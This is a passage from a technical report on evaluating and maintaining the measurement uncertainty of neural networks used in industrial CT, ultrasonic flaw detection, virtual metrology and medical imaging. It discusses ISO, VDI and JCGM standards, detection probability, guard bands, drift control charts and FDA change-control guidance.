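Lanza and colleagues also cite the turbine-blade case mentioned at the start of this report, where the result was reported as a fall in the mean deviation of measured pores from 188 µm to 36 µm. The figures come from *AI and Deep Learning drive enhancements in aerospace* (2025), a customer story by Hexagon, which sells the software. The customer was Safran Tech, part of the aircraft-equipment group Safran. In Hexagon's account, the figures are for the position of the blade's surface in the root zone, where the blade attaches to the engine. The account does not mention pores, so the figures are not evidence about pore size.

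Turbine blades absorb X-rays strongly, which causes noise and false structures in CT images. Safran's first attempts with CT were accurate to no better than 100 µm. Safran then paired CT scans with optical scans of the outer surface and trained a network on 18 labelled examples to predict which voxels lay on the surface. The deviation fell by about four-fifths in the root zone and by half at the platform, next to the root.

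This is a substantial improvement, but it is not a calibration. Hexagon gives no uncertainty for the optical scans or for the 36 µm figure. If the same optical scanner supplied both the training labels and the comparison values, any systematic error in it would not show up in the comparison. An optical scanner also cannot measure the internal dimensions of an intact blade, which are the ones Safran had found CT too inaccurate for.

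The missing uncertainty is typical of the field. Lanza and colleagues suggest that treating uncertainty consistently, making models interpretable and quantifying risk may matter most for the future of learned measurement. They find that the field uses both traceable metrological evaluations of uncertainty and looser data-driven ones. In their classification, the GUM documents cover Bayesian networks but not ensembles, quantile regression or conformal prediction, and classification scores are not traceable at all.

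A method's place in this scheme does not show whether its numbers are right. The review describes a study of tool wear that ran a network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout and obtained "sufficiently narrow and robust" intervals. Narrow intervals help only if they contain the true wear as often as stated, and dropout's intervals were too narrow in PTB's benchmark.

### Measuring a calibrated workpiece

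Factories can already evaluate uncertainty when no formula describes the whole measurement, by measuring a similar part that has been calibrated, so its dimensions are known. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011, ISO 15530-3) sets out the procedure for coordinate measuring machines, which usually touch a part with a probe. The user handles and measures the calibrated part exactly like a production part, in at least 10 cycles and with at least 20 measurements in total. VDI's *Computed tomography in dimensional measurement* (2015, VDI/VDE 2630 Part 2.1) provides a procedure for computed tomography (CT). A presentation by FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2014) describes the draft of that guideline, which also required at least 20 repetitions under the conditions of the real measurement.

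The VDI/VDE formula for the expanded uncertainty is:

U = k × √(u_ref² + u_p² + u_w² + b²)

Here u_ref is the uncertainty of the reference value, u_p the scatter of the procedure, u_w the effect of variation in the workpiece, and b the bias. In *Assessment of the measurement procedure for dimensional metrology with X-ray computed tomography*, Kraemer and Lanza (2016) applied this approach to three ruby spheres 2 mm in diameter. The table shows two of their results in micrometres.

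| Contribution | Diameter of sphere 1 | Distance between spheres 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value, u_ref | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Procedure, u_p | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Workpiece temperature, u_w | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bias, b | 13.24 | −0.87 |
| **Expanded uncertainty (k = 2)** | **26.5** | **2.2** |

Repeated scans of sphere 1 agreed to a fraction of a micrometre, yet the measured diameter was wrong by 13 µm. This error depended strongly on the choice of threshold, and the simplest threshold gave an offset of about 18.5 µm. The distance between two spheres' centres was much less affected, because a misplaced boundary moves outwards equally on all sides of a sphere and leaves its centre in place. A network that replaces the threshold therefore acts on the step that can cause the largest errors, and repeat scans alone would not reveal them.

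The formula treats the bias as if it were a random error. The GUM recommends correcting the bias instead, which could reduce the expanded uncertainty of the diameter to about 1.3 µm if the correction were exact. Kraemer and Lanza did not correct it because they could not separate its causes. The three spheres also had different biases, of 13.2, 8.7 and 8.2 µm. Correcting sphere 1 by the bias of sphere 2 would have left an error of 4.6 µm. If the 36 µm for the turbine blade is an uncorrected bias, it alone contributes ±72 µm to the expanded uncertainty.

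*Modeling of coordinate measurement uncertainty using an expert system* (Owczarek, Wilk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workpiece method is still the most common way to estimate the uncertainty of coordinate measurements. The method takes so long that some operators instead use the machine's maximum permissible error, a limit specified by the manufacturer. In the paper's example, this limit is 2.3 µm for a 100 mm ring measured by touch. The expanded uncertainties of four touch measurements of the ring's diameter ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 µm, so the limit was far too high an estimate for one measurement and too low for another.

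Simulating the scan could save time, but no standard procedure exists for qualifying the simulation software or the digital models it uses (Hausotte, 2025).

### What "similar" means for a network

ISO requires the calibrated workpiece to resemble the production parts. Dimensions below 250 mm must match within 25 mm, larger ones within 10%, and angles within 5°. The material, surface texture and form error must be similar in the ways that affect function, and the measuring strategy must be identical.

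These limits make sense for a probe that touches a machined surface, but they are far too loose for flaws, because a 1 mm pore and a 20 mm cavity differ by less than 25 mm and would count as a match. They also leave out properties that can affect a network, such as image contrast, false streaks from neighbouring metal, and the shapes of the flaws in its training data.

Blum, Hild and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast Industrial Computed Tomography for Remanufacturing* that similarity can end abruptly. Their network extracts the surface of a bevel gear from a CT scan of a complete angle grinder. They prepared five gears with different wear and damage, trained the network on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. The training scans used between 900 and 3,000 projections. Within that range, the overlap between the network's output and the true gear averaged 0.94 to 0.96 in each of the five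 tests, where 1 is perfect. Scan time could fall from 12.5 minutes to less than 4 with little loss.

Below 900 projections, errors rose steeply and were concentrated in certain areas of the gear. The gear, machine and fixture had not changed, so anyone comparing only the workpieces would have found them perfectly similar. Measuring a calibrated workpiece without the affected features might not have revealed the problem either.

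Even within the trained range, overlap is a poor guide to measurement quality. Blum and colleagues report boundary errors of 1.4 to 2.4 mm, meaning 95% of the boundary lay within that distance of the reference. The values include 1.414, 2.000, 2.236 and 2.449, which are √2, √4, √5 and √6. These are distances between points on a grid with a spacing of 1, so the unit is probably voxels rather than millimetres. With the network's 0.25 mm voxels, the errors would be about 0.4 to 0.6 mm, which is still large compared with a typical gear tolerance.

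The number of calibrated workpieces matters too. ISO allows a user to make all 20 measurements on one workpiece. Suppose a network's sizing error varies from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, and repeat scans of one flaw scatter by 0.05 mm. If the network happens to have a bias of only 0.02 mm on the flaw in the calibrated workpiece, 20 scans of it give:

u = √(0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.054 mm

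The uncertainty for a new flaw is √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.16 mm, about three times the 0.05 mm component alone. The difference belongs in u_w, the variation between workpieces, but a single workpiece isn't enough to estimate it. Scanning 20 different flaws once each would give far better evidence than scanning one flaw 20 times.

For a network, a calibrated workpiece is therefore similar enough to production parts if the network makes the same kind of errors on both. A plant can check this with the commutability test described earlier, by comparing the network's bias on the calibrated workpieces with its bias on production parts that the plant then cuts open. None of these workpieces or parts should appear in the training data.

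### Virtual metrology

In virtual metrology, a model predicts a part's dimensions from production data. Factories usually measure only a sample from each batch, so a defective part can reach a customer. Schmitt argues that predictions could cover every part without interrupting production.

Lanza and colleagues find that most applications concern cutting processes and predict geometry. In one study, a model predicted the diameter and concentricity of drilled holes from the drill's torque. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, outperformed neural networks at this task. A later study with deeper networks did not improve on models with hand-picked features. Another study predicted the length of bent copper wires for electric motors from the torques in the bending machine.

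The method cannot detect a fault that does not affect the process data. If a part shifts in its clamp without changing the torque, the predicted diameter stays the same. A small average error is also easy to achieve on a stable process. If hole diameters vary around their target with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, a model that predicts the target for every hole has a typical error of 0.02 mm but never identifies a bad hole. A plant should therefore compare a model's error with the natural variation of the process and test the model on parts that are out of tolerance.

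Another weakness is that models trained on one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on others, according to *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026). A virtual measurement therefore needs a separate calibration on each machine. For micro gears, Bilen proposes an uncertainty budget that uses Monte Carlo to combine model uncertainty with uncertainty in the inputs and labels, similar to the nested method described earlier.

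### The probability of detection

All these methods assume that there is a flaw to measure and that somebody has found it. Inspectors describe their ability to find flaws with a probability of detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of size a. To obtain the curve, they inspect test blocks with known flaws and record each flaw as a hit or a miss. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results, such as:

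POD(a) = 1/(1 + (a₅₀/a)^β)

Here a₅₀ is the flaw size found half the time and β sets the steepness of the curve. If a₅₀ = 1.0 mm and β = 4, the POD is 94% at 2.0 mm and reaches 90% at 1.73 mm. The 1.73 mm figure is an estimate from a limited number of flaws, so inspectors quote a₉₀/₉₅, the size they can claim to find with 90% probability at 95% confidence. If the estimate has a relative standard uncertainty of 12%, a₉₀/₉₅ is about 2.1 mm. Testing more flaws would bring a₉₀/₉₅ closer to 1.73 mm.

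A simpler demonstration uses 29 flaws of one size, and the inspection has to find them all. If the POD were only 90%, the chance of passing would be:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

Passing therefore gives slightly more than 95% confidence that the POD is at least 90% at that size. Good systems often fail the test. One with a true POD of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and one with 98% passes 56%. If the plan allows one miss, it needs 46 flaws.

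*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) applies this approach to machine-learned flaw detection, using hits and misses instead of echo strength. Methods based on echo strength need fewer test blocks, but they leave out the inspector's judgement. In noisy welds of austenitic stainless steel, detection depends on recognising a pattern, and a strong echo alone is not enough. The same reasoning applies to a network, which also responds to patterns.

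POD figures for networks are still less common than general performance scores. Lanza and colleagues cite a study of 3D-printed metal in which a random forest achieved an F1 score above 85% for defects larger than 90 µm. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. A model that found only 75% of the defects would score 85% if 98% of its alarms were correct. The score also doesn't show how detection varies with defect size, and it comes with no confidence limit.

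Any POD figure must be accompanied by the false-call rate, because a network that marks every part as flawed would find all 29 flaws and still be useless. The plant should measure both at the threshold it will use in production.

**Independence** of the test flaws is a bigger problem for networks than for people. Flawed test blocks are expensive, so developers create virtual flaws by altering recorded signals to imitate flaws of other lengths, depths and positions. This is a good way to enlarge a training set, but in a test, 29 virtual flaws made from three real cracks may behave like only three independent trials. A network with a POD of 90% would then have up to a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing, instead of 4.7% (0.9²⁹).

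**The shape of the curve** is also an assumption. The formula makes detection almost certain for very large flaws, which is reasonable if a larger flaw gives a clearer signal. But a network could miss a large flaw because it looks unlike anything in the training data. The test set therefore needs some large, unusual flaws, even though a human inspector would detect them easily.

### Missed flaws and mis-sized flaws

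A network can have an excellent POD and still size flaws badly. The fuel-channel network needs to mark only one point on each flaw, so its hits do not show whether it could measure a length. The scatter of a network's sizing errors also leaves out the flaws it missed, because they never received a measured value, so a network that sizes flaws accurately may still miss many of them.

Calibrating only on detected flaws can also bias the size estimates. Suppose a network finds a 1 mm crack only when noise strengthens its echo, and that stronger echoes produce larger estimates. The network will then overestimate, on average, the 1 mm cracks it finds. A laboratory that corrects for this will underestimate 1 mm cracks that someone else has found and passed to the network for sizing. The flaws used for calibration should therefore be selected in the same way as those the network will size in practice.

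The division of work between people and software determines which error matters most. Avio Aero's *AI-assisted Computed Tomography (CT) inspection in production for GE9X turbine blades* (2026) describes how the engine-parts maker uses AI at its plant in Cameri, Italy, to review CT scans of 3D-printed blades for the GE9X jet engine. The software marks possible defects, and certified operators confirm them or dismiss false calls. The operators' review protects sound blades from being scrapped. But if operators looked only at the marked places, they could not catch a defect the software had missed, and the POD of the whole inspection could be no better than the software's.

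### Decision rules and guard bands

An inspector uses a decision rule to accept or reject a part based on a size and its uncertainty. JCGM's guide to conformity decisions, JCGM 106, and the standard ISO 14253-1 both cover such rules. They usually place a guard band, or safety margin, between the specification limit and the acceptance limit. Schmitt shows the ISO 14253-1 version for a dimension with an upper and a lower limit, where the expanded uncertainty narrows the acceptable range at both ends.

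Suppose a crack may be at most 2.0 mm deep and the standard uncertainty is 0.2 mm. With normally distributed errors, 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.645 standard uncertainties above the measured value. For a risk of at most 5%, the plant should accept only readings below:

2.0 − 1.645 × 0.2 = 1.67 mm

A crack measured at 1.7 mm is 1.5 standard uncertainties below the limit and has a 6.7% chance of exceeding it, so the plant rejects the part. Using the whole expanded uncertainty (k = 2) as the guard band would lower the acceptance limit to 1.6 mm and the risk at that limit to 2.3%.

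The rule is only as good as the value of u. The table shows how the uncertainty affects both the danger and the cost.

| Standard uncertainty | Acceptance limit for 5% risk | Chance that a reading of 1.7 mm exceeds 2.0 mm | Chance of rejecting a sound part with a 1.8 mm crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 1.84 mm | 0.1% | 36% |
| 0.2 mm | 1.67 mm | 6.7% | 74% |
| 0.4 mm | 1.34 mm | 23% | 87% |

If a developer states a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm but the true value is 0.4 mm, a crack that reads 1.7 mm has a 23% chance of being too deep. At the acceptance limit of 1.67 mm, the risk is about 20% instead of the intended 5%. An error of this size is plausible for a network, since using the uncertainty of the mean of 30 outputs for a single output can understate the scatter by a factor of 5.5. Reducing the true uncertainty also saves money, as the last column shows, because a smaller guard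 band leads to less scrap.

These risks do not account for how common each crack depth is, which mattered in the earlier example of two plants with the same network. If past inspections show depths with a mean of 1.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, the chance that a crack with a reading of 1.7 mm exceeds 2.0 mm is 0.1%. If the mean depth were 2.5 mm, the chance would be 37%. JCGM 106 allows the use of such prior knowledge. This is safe only while the production process stays the same, and an inspection should detect when that process has gone wrong.

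The guard band also doesn't reduce the chance of missing a flaw. For a crack 2.4 mm deep, the POD curve above gives a 2.9% chance of a miss. With u = 0.2 mm, the chance that the network finds the crack but reads it below the acceptance limit of 1.67 mm is only about 0.01%, so nearly all the risk comes from missing it. With u = 0.4 mm and the same limit, the chance of undersizing rises to 3.3% and the total risk to 6.2%. A plant in the first situation should spend on better detection, while one in the second needs better sizing as well.

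### Thresholds chosen on a test set

Many inspection networks output a score for "defective" rather than a measurement such as crack depth. The developer tries various thresholds on a test set and keeps one with an acceptable error rate. This can work well, but the error rate depends on the cases in the test set.

Suppose the test set contains only harmless cracks of 1 mm and dangerous ones of 3 mm, and the score depends on apparent depth with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm. A threshold equivalent to 2.4 mm performs well on this test set, accepting 0.1% of the dangerous cracks and almost never rejecting a harmless one. In production, it would accept 84% of cracks that are 2.2 mm deep, although they exceed the 2.0 mm limit. A guard band avoids this error because its calculation starts from that limit.

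The proportion of bad parts among those inspected also affects how many accepted parts are bad. If a network accepts 90% of good parts and 10% of bad ones, and half the test parts are bad, then 10% of the accepted parts are bad. In a factory where 1% of parts are bad, the figure is 0.1%. Neither percentage gives the risk for a particular part whose crack is close to the limit.

If the permitted depth falls from 2.0 to 1.8 mm, a developer whose network estimates depth can lower the acceptance limit from 1.67 to 1.47 mm and keep the existing calibration, provided it covers that range. If the network outputs a defect score instead, the developer has to relabel the test parts and choose a new threshold, and may need to retrain the network.

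Some methods lie between the two. Lanza and colleagues describe one that treats a model as a measuring instrument and derives its uncertainty from a uniform distribution whose half-width is the model's largest error on a set of data. This uncertainty tends to grow with the size of the data set. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, the largest of 50 errors is typically about 0.5 mm, which gives u = 0.29 mm. The largest of 1,000 is about 0.7 mm, which gives 0.40 mm. Both values are safe for this example, but testing more parts should not increase the uncertainty assigned to the same network.

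A threshold on a probability can be equivalent to a guard band. If a network gives the probability that a crack exceeds 2.0 mm, accepting a part when that probability is below 5% is the same rule as accepting readings below 1.67 mm, as long as the probability is calculated from the same reading and the same 0.2 mm uncertainty. The plant then needs evidence that the probabilities are correct for cracks close to the limit. For a network that outputs only a score, that evidence must come from many parts with cracks of about 2 mm, each with a reference depth from sectioning or another independent method.

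## Keeping the uncertainty statement valid in service

The acceptance limit of 1.67 mm for cracks is valid only while the network's readings have no bias and their standard uncertainty stays at 0.2 mm. If, after a year in use, the network reads every crack 0.2 mm too shallow, a crack that reads 1.67 mm has a 26% chance of exceeding the 2.0 mm limit instead of 5%, and the output looks the same. An uncertainty statement holds only for the conditions under which the laboratory evaluated it, so someone has to check that those conditions still apply.

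### What ends its validity

| Change | Effect on the measurement | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New weights, so a new bias and scatter | The version number changes, but average accuracy may not |
| Software update | Images may reach the network in a different form | Release notes, or different outputs for stored scans |
| New scanner or reconstruction method | Different noise and edge sharpness | The image file records it, but the outputs look normal |
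| Changed population | Types or sizes of case that were rare in the calibration | No sign in any single result |
| Sensor drift | Inputs shift slowly | No sign without a reference |
| Faulty reference standard | The calibration itself was wrong | A notice from the laboratory, if it reaches the user |

Several of these changes can occur together. For brain imaging across many sites, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists scanner field strengths of 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla, pulse sequences that differ between manufacturers, and drift in patient demographics. Any of these differences can break conformal prediction's assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

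The last row of the table concerns an error higher up the traceability chain. Shah, McIntee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Secure Calibration for Safety-Critical IoT* that when a laboratory withdraws the calibration of a reference instrument, the devices calibrated from it keep their old values until their next calibration. They propose digital records that a user can check against the whole chain before each measurement.

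### Measured losses of coverage

An air-quality sensor provides the clearest example of an unnoticed loss of validity. The device stood beside a certified carbon monoxide analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate the analyser's reading from the device's five sensor signals, temperature and humidity, using only data from before 1 December 2004. On held-out hours from that period, nominal 95% intervals covered 93% to 97% of the readings. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for a deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression.

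Typical errors roughly doubled because winter conditions and ageing sensors had changed the relation between the signals and the gas concentration. Coverage was already low in December, so validation on the preceding months did not reveal the problem. The inputs also showed little sign of it, since at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range on any single input.

A change in the mix of patients can have a similar effect. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, measured the volumes of three parts of brain tumours on MRI. In their calibration set, 30% of patients had glioblastoma and 70% had meningioma. When they tested a group in which 82% of patients had glioblastoma, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell to about 80% for all three parts.

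For dead tissue inside the tumour, coverage fell from 90% to 80% while the overlap between the network's outline and the reference rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Overlap is the usual quality score for outlines, and it would not have revealed the drop in coverage. One likely reason is that overlap is a relative score, whereas the intervals are in millilitres, and the same relative error means more millilitres in a larger tumour.

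Lambert and colleagues restored most of the coverage with weighted conformal prediction. Weighting by tumour type raised it to between 87% and 90%, but the average interval for dead tissue widened from 6.2 to 13.0 ml. The method needs images from the new population but not reference volumes, and it works only for moderate changes.

Coverage can fall much further. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), conformal intervals meant to cover at least 80% of cases covered only 46% on a dataset of ventricular volumes.

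### Fixing the version and the permitted inputs

To keep an uncertainty statement valid, a laboratory first records what it calibrated. The record should cover the network's weights, the software that prepares the images, the scanner model and the reconstruction settings. A change to any of these counts as a change of instrument.

The next step is to list the permitted inputs, based on the calibration data, and to make the software return "no result" for anything else. For a nodule network, the list might include two makes of scanner, slices of 0.5 to 2.5 mm and diameters of 4 to 30 mm. The software can read the scanner and slice thickness from the image file. The diameter is harder to check because only the network's estimate is available, and a network that underestimates large diameters might report a 35 mm mass as 29 mm. The upper limit on the output therefore needs to be somewhat below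 30 mm.

It is hard to predict how much an estimator's error will grow outside its training range. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the typical error grew 1.4-fold for a model of a power plant in hotter weather than any in the training data, but 70-fold for a model of the water resistance of yacht hulls at speeds above the training range. Plant operators should not assume that an estimator is nearly as accurate slightly outside its range as inside it.

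Range checks would have accepted nearly all the winter air readings, whereas weighted conformal prediction gave no finite interval for 68% of the winter hours and achieved 95% coverage on the rest. An operator who needs hourly values may find that many gaps unacceptable, but the gaps would at least have signalled a problem.

### Check standards and control charts

A check standard is an object that the user measures at intervals to see whether the results have changed. It must be stable but does not need a certified value, because the user compares each reading with earlier ones.

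If a network's output for a stored image differs even slightly after an update, the software has changed. Stored images cannot reveal a fault in the scanner or probe, so staff have to measure a physical object again to detect one.

Suppose the plant that inspects for cracks keeps a steel block with a notch about 1.5 mm deep. Soon after calibration, staff inspect the block on 20 different days and get a mean of 1.52 mm with a standard deviation s of 0.10 mm. The value of s is smaller than the network's standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm because production cracks vary in shape and the notch does not. The control limits are 3s from the mean, at 1.22 and 1.82 mm, and a reading outside them raises an alarm.

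Staff then measure the block every week. After week 4, someone replaces the ultrasonic probe without recording it, and the network starts to read 0.2 mm too shallow.

| Week | Reading (mm) | Distance below the mean | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | −0.3s | 0 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.8s | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.60 | −0.8s | 0 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.3s | 0 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.7s | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.1s | 1.8 |
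| 7 | 1.27 | 2.5s | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.38 | 1.4s | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 2.2s | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 3.3s | 9.2 |

The first reading outside the control limits comes in week 10, six checks after the change. The last column shows a more sensitive rule, the cumulative sum chart. Each week, staff add the reading's distance below the mean, in units of s, to a running sum, subtract 0.5, and reset the sum to zero if it is negative. A sum above 5 raises an alarm, which happens here in week 9. A second sum does the same for readings above the mean.

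### How many checks it takes

The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Bias | Single readings, limits at 3s | Means of four readings | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 1,480 | 465 |
| 0.5s | 155 | 176 | 38 |
| 1s | 44 | 25 | 10 |
| 2s | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In this example, a bias of one standard uncertainty is 0.2 mm, or 2s, and takes about six single readings to notice, or four with the running sum. If readings of the block scattered by 0.2 mm, the same bias would be 1s and would take 44 readings, or 10 with the running sum. A repeatable check standard is therefore worth some effort, because it reveals a bias in fewer readings.

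The interval between checks determines how many parts pass through before the alarm. If the plant inspects 100 parts a day, five days a week, about 3,000 parts pass through over six weekly checks and about 600 over six daily checks.

After a known change, such as a new probe, the plant can take a batch of readings at once. It needs 11 readings to have a 90% chance of detecting a bias of 1s, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, if the earlier mean is known exactly, and 23 if that mean comes from 20 readings.

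A block cannot reveal a change in the parts themselves, such as a new alloy with differently shaped cracks, so the plant also has to section some production parts from time to time and compare the true crack depths with the network's readings. Counting how many intervals contain the true depth takes many parts. To detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%, for example, the plant could test 100 parts and raise an alarm at 16 or more misses. This rule would detect the fall 87% of the time and give a false alarm 4% of the time. The mean and scatter of the errors usually reveal a problem with fewer parts.

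### Recalibrating and comparing sites

The drift allowed in the uncertainty budget determines the recalibration schedule. Suppose past records show that the sensor drifts by up to 0.03 mm a month in either direction, and the budget allows a standard uncertainty of 0.10 mm for drift. After t months, the drift could be anywhere within ±0.03t mm, so its standard uncertainty is 0.03t/√3 mm. This reaches 0.10 mm after 5.8 months, so the plant should recalibrate the sensor at least that often.

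When a check raises an alarm, staff promptly repeat it. If it fails again, they stop accepting parts and look for the cause, and results since the last reliable check are in doubt. If the network has been reading 0.2 mm too shallow, the acceptance limit should have been 1.47 mm instead of 1.67 mm, so the plant needs to recall the accepted parts with readings between those values. The plant can find these parts only if it has kept the readings as well as the acceptance decisions.

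A company with several plants can also send the same blocks to all of them. Suppose one plant measures a notch as 1.52 mm and another as 1.95 mm, each with an expanded uncertainty of 0.40 mm. Laboratories usually divide the difference by the combined expanded uncertainty, and treat a ratio above 1 as a disagreement:

0.43/√(0.40² + 0.40²) = 0.76

The plants agree by this formula, but it assumes independent errors, and both plants use the same network. If network errors common to both plants contribute 0.15 mm to each plant's standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm, they cancel in the difference and leave √(0.2² − 0.15²) = 0.13 mm per plant. The expanded uncertainty of the difference then falls from 0.57 to 0.37 mm, and the ratio of the difference to its expanded uncertainty rises to 1.15, so one plant probably has a fault. Even perfect agreement would not rule out an error in the shared network, so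 at least one block needs an independent reference value.

### A thermocouple with a built-in reference

All these checks require someone to interrupt the work and measure a known object. NPL's self-validating thermocouple avoids this because it has a built-in reference. *Towards Digitalization of Temperature Measurements* (Pearce, Veltcheva and colleagues, 2022) calls thermocouple drift insidious because nothing in the process indicates it. Heat, contamination, vibration and radiation can all cause drift.

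The metal ingot sits next to the measuring tip, inside a sheath 7 mm across. The heat it absorbs while melting produces the plateau in the indicated temperature. Gold melts at 1064.18 °C, so if the thermocouple indicates 1061.2 °C on the plateau, it reads 3.0 °C too low, and the user can correct the reading without removing the thermocouple from the furnace.

NPL's learned model now finds the plateau, a search that was hard to automate because noise and other disturbances can resemble one. A learned method suits this task because the correction is traceable through the melting point, which does not depend on the training data, and the model only has to identify when melting starts. But if it places the start of melting 0.5 °C too high on the curve, every corrected temperature will be 0.5 °C too low, so the uncertainty of this step belongs in the budget.

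The reference works only when the furnace passes through its melting temperature, and one melting point cannot show how the drift varies at other temperatures. The metal and crucible must also stay intact. *Integrated self-validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 °C* (Tucker, 2018) found a nickel–carbon alloy much more robust than a cobalt–carbon one in the type of graphite crucible tested. *Optimizing miniature phase change cells for in-process self-validating thermocouples* reports that the device is on trial in heat-treatment plants in the UK and Europe.

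A hospital could copy the idea by placing a small calibrated sphere beside the patient in every scan. This would reveal a wrong pixel size or an unexpected change in sharpness, but not a change in how the network measures nodules, because a sphere in air is much easier to outline than a nodule.

### Changes approved in advance

Metrologists recalibrate an instrument after any change that could affect its readings. For a network, that includes every retraining. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, normally need a new authorisation before making a significant change. The US regulator can authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so that the manufacturer does not need a new application for each one.

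FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, proposes a policy for such plans in medical devices more generally.

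Permitted changes can include retraining on new data and accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. The manufacturer must not release a version that fails because of the planned change. Comparing with the original helps because small differences can accumulate. If each update may raise the measured diameter by 0.2 mm over the previous version, five updates could raise it by 1.0 mm.

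The two approaches are compatible. The plan determines whether the manufacturer may release the new version, and calibration determines the uncertainty of its results, so a version can pass the plan's tests and still make the old uncertainty statement wrong. Suppose the original network has no bias and a scatter of 0.5 mm, and the retrained one has a bias of 0.4 mm and a scatter of 0.3 mm. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 mm, so the new version would pass a criterion based on that error. But an unchanged nodule measured with the old version last year and the new one this year would appear to have grown by 0.4 mm on average.

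The table shows what a plan would need in addition to FDA's recommendations to preserve a traceable uncertainty.

| Part of the plan | FDA's recommendation | Addition for a traceable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Separate from the data used for training and tuning | Reference values with stated uncertainties and a documented link to the metre |
| Acceptance criteria | Set in advance for each change | Limits on the expanded uncertainty and on the change in bias at each size |
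| Comparison of versions | With the original and the latest version | The same stored scans for every version, so that image noise largely cancels |
| New make of scanner | Allowed if the plan specifies it | A separate calibration on that make |
| Labelling | Current performance and how users will learn of changes | An uncertainty for each version, and a rule for comparing results from different versions |
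| Monitoring | Real-world monitoring where appropriate, and any triggers for retraining | A check standard at each site, with a new baseline after each update |

The gap in the first row is the hardest to close. FDA asks whether the reference represents the best available process for determining the truth, and accepts that this process may be a clinician's interpretation. Testing against such a reference may give reasonable evidence of clinical performance, but a bias shared by the clinicians would persist from version to version without causing any test to fail.

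Comparing versions is much easier. If the differences between two versions' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, running both on 25 stored scans gives the change in bias with a standard uncertainty of 0.3/√25 = 0.06 mm, so the 0.4 mm change above would be easy to detect.

FDA allows a plan to include updates that differ between sites, and will consider automatic ones. If each hospital's network adapts to its own patients, each network needs its own calibration. If a network adapts continuously, there is no fixed version to calibrate, and a control chart cannot distinguish learning from drift. To keep the uncertainty traceable, the manufacturer would have to freeze the network at intervals and calibrate each frozen version before anyone uses it.

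A plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes. If a hospital installs new reconstruction software on its scanner, the network's version number stays the same and the manufacturer may never hear of it. The hospital's own check standard is then the most likely way to discover that the measured diameters have changed.

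## What medical device regulators accept

In the United States, FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a neural network that makes medical measurements. In the European Union, independent assessors called notified bodies check most such devices against EU law. Both want evidence that a measurement is accurate enough for its purpose. Neither FDA's guidance nor the EU's device rules call for a GUM uncertainty budget or a documented traceability chain from a tumour volume back to the metre.

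### FDA's guidance on quantitative imaging

FDA's main document on measurements from images is its June 2022 guidance, which it describes as reflecting its current review practices. The guidance covers every radiological device that derives a number from an image, from an on-screen ruler to a fully automatic neural network. It does not cover the number's medical meaning. If a program reports the percentage by which an artery has narrowed, the guidance covers the accuracy of that figure but not how it relates to the patient's risk of a cardiac event.

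FDA took its vocabulary partly from the VIM and partly from QIBA. It uses the VIM's definitions of measurand and uncertainty, but omits the closing phrase of the uncertainty definition, "based on the information used". It partly makes up for this by asking manufacturers to report the conditions under which they evaluated the uncertainty.

The FDA defines bias as the systematic difference from the true value, but accuracy as closeness to an "accepted reference value". If the readers who set the reference value share a 1 mm error and a network reproduces it, the network therefore counts as accurate even though its bias is 1 mm. The VIM defines accuracy relative to a true value, so this inconsistency doesn't arise.

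Sources of error fall into three groups. Patient characteristics include weight, heart rate, implants and movement of the surrounding tissue. Image acquisition includes the scanner's make, model and software version, the X-ray dose, the timing of any contrast agent, and the reconstruction algorithm. Image processing includes filter settings, software version and manual outlining. FDA suggests a sensitivity analysis to find out which sources matter most. If a different reconstruction algorithm changes a network's diameter estimates by 0.6 mm and a different dose changes them by 0.1 mm, the manufacturer knows to restrict the algorithm.

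The list is open-ended, but it does not mention the training data, the labels or the uncertainty of the reference values. FDA asks separately for a brief summary of how the developer trained the algorithm.

The submission describes the algorithm, the permitted patients and scanners, and the check that rejects unsuitable images. The manufacturer then chooses a reference standard, sets acceptance criteria, collects data and compares the results with the criteria, in that order. FDA wants the performance specifications of all quantitative functions to include uncertainty. The uncertainty should cover the whole operating range and be in the units of the measurand where possible.

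The artery program shows why the whole range matters. If the vessel is normally D wide and its narrowest point is d wide, the narrowing is:

S = 1 − d/D

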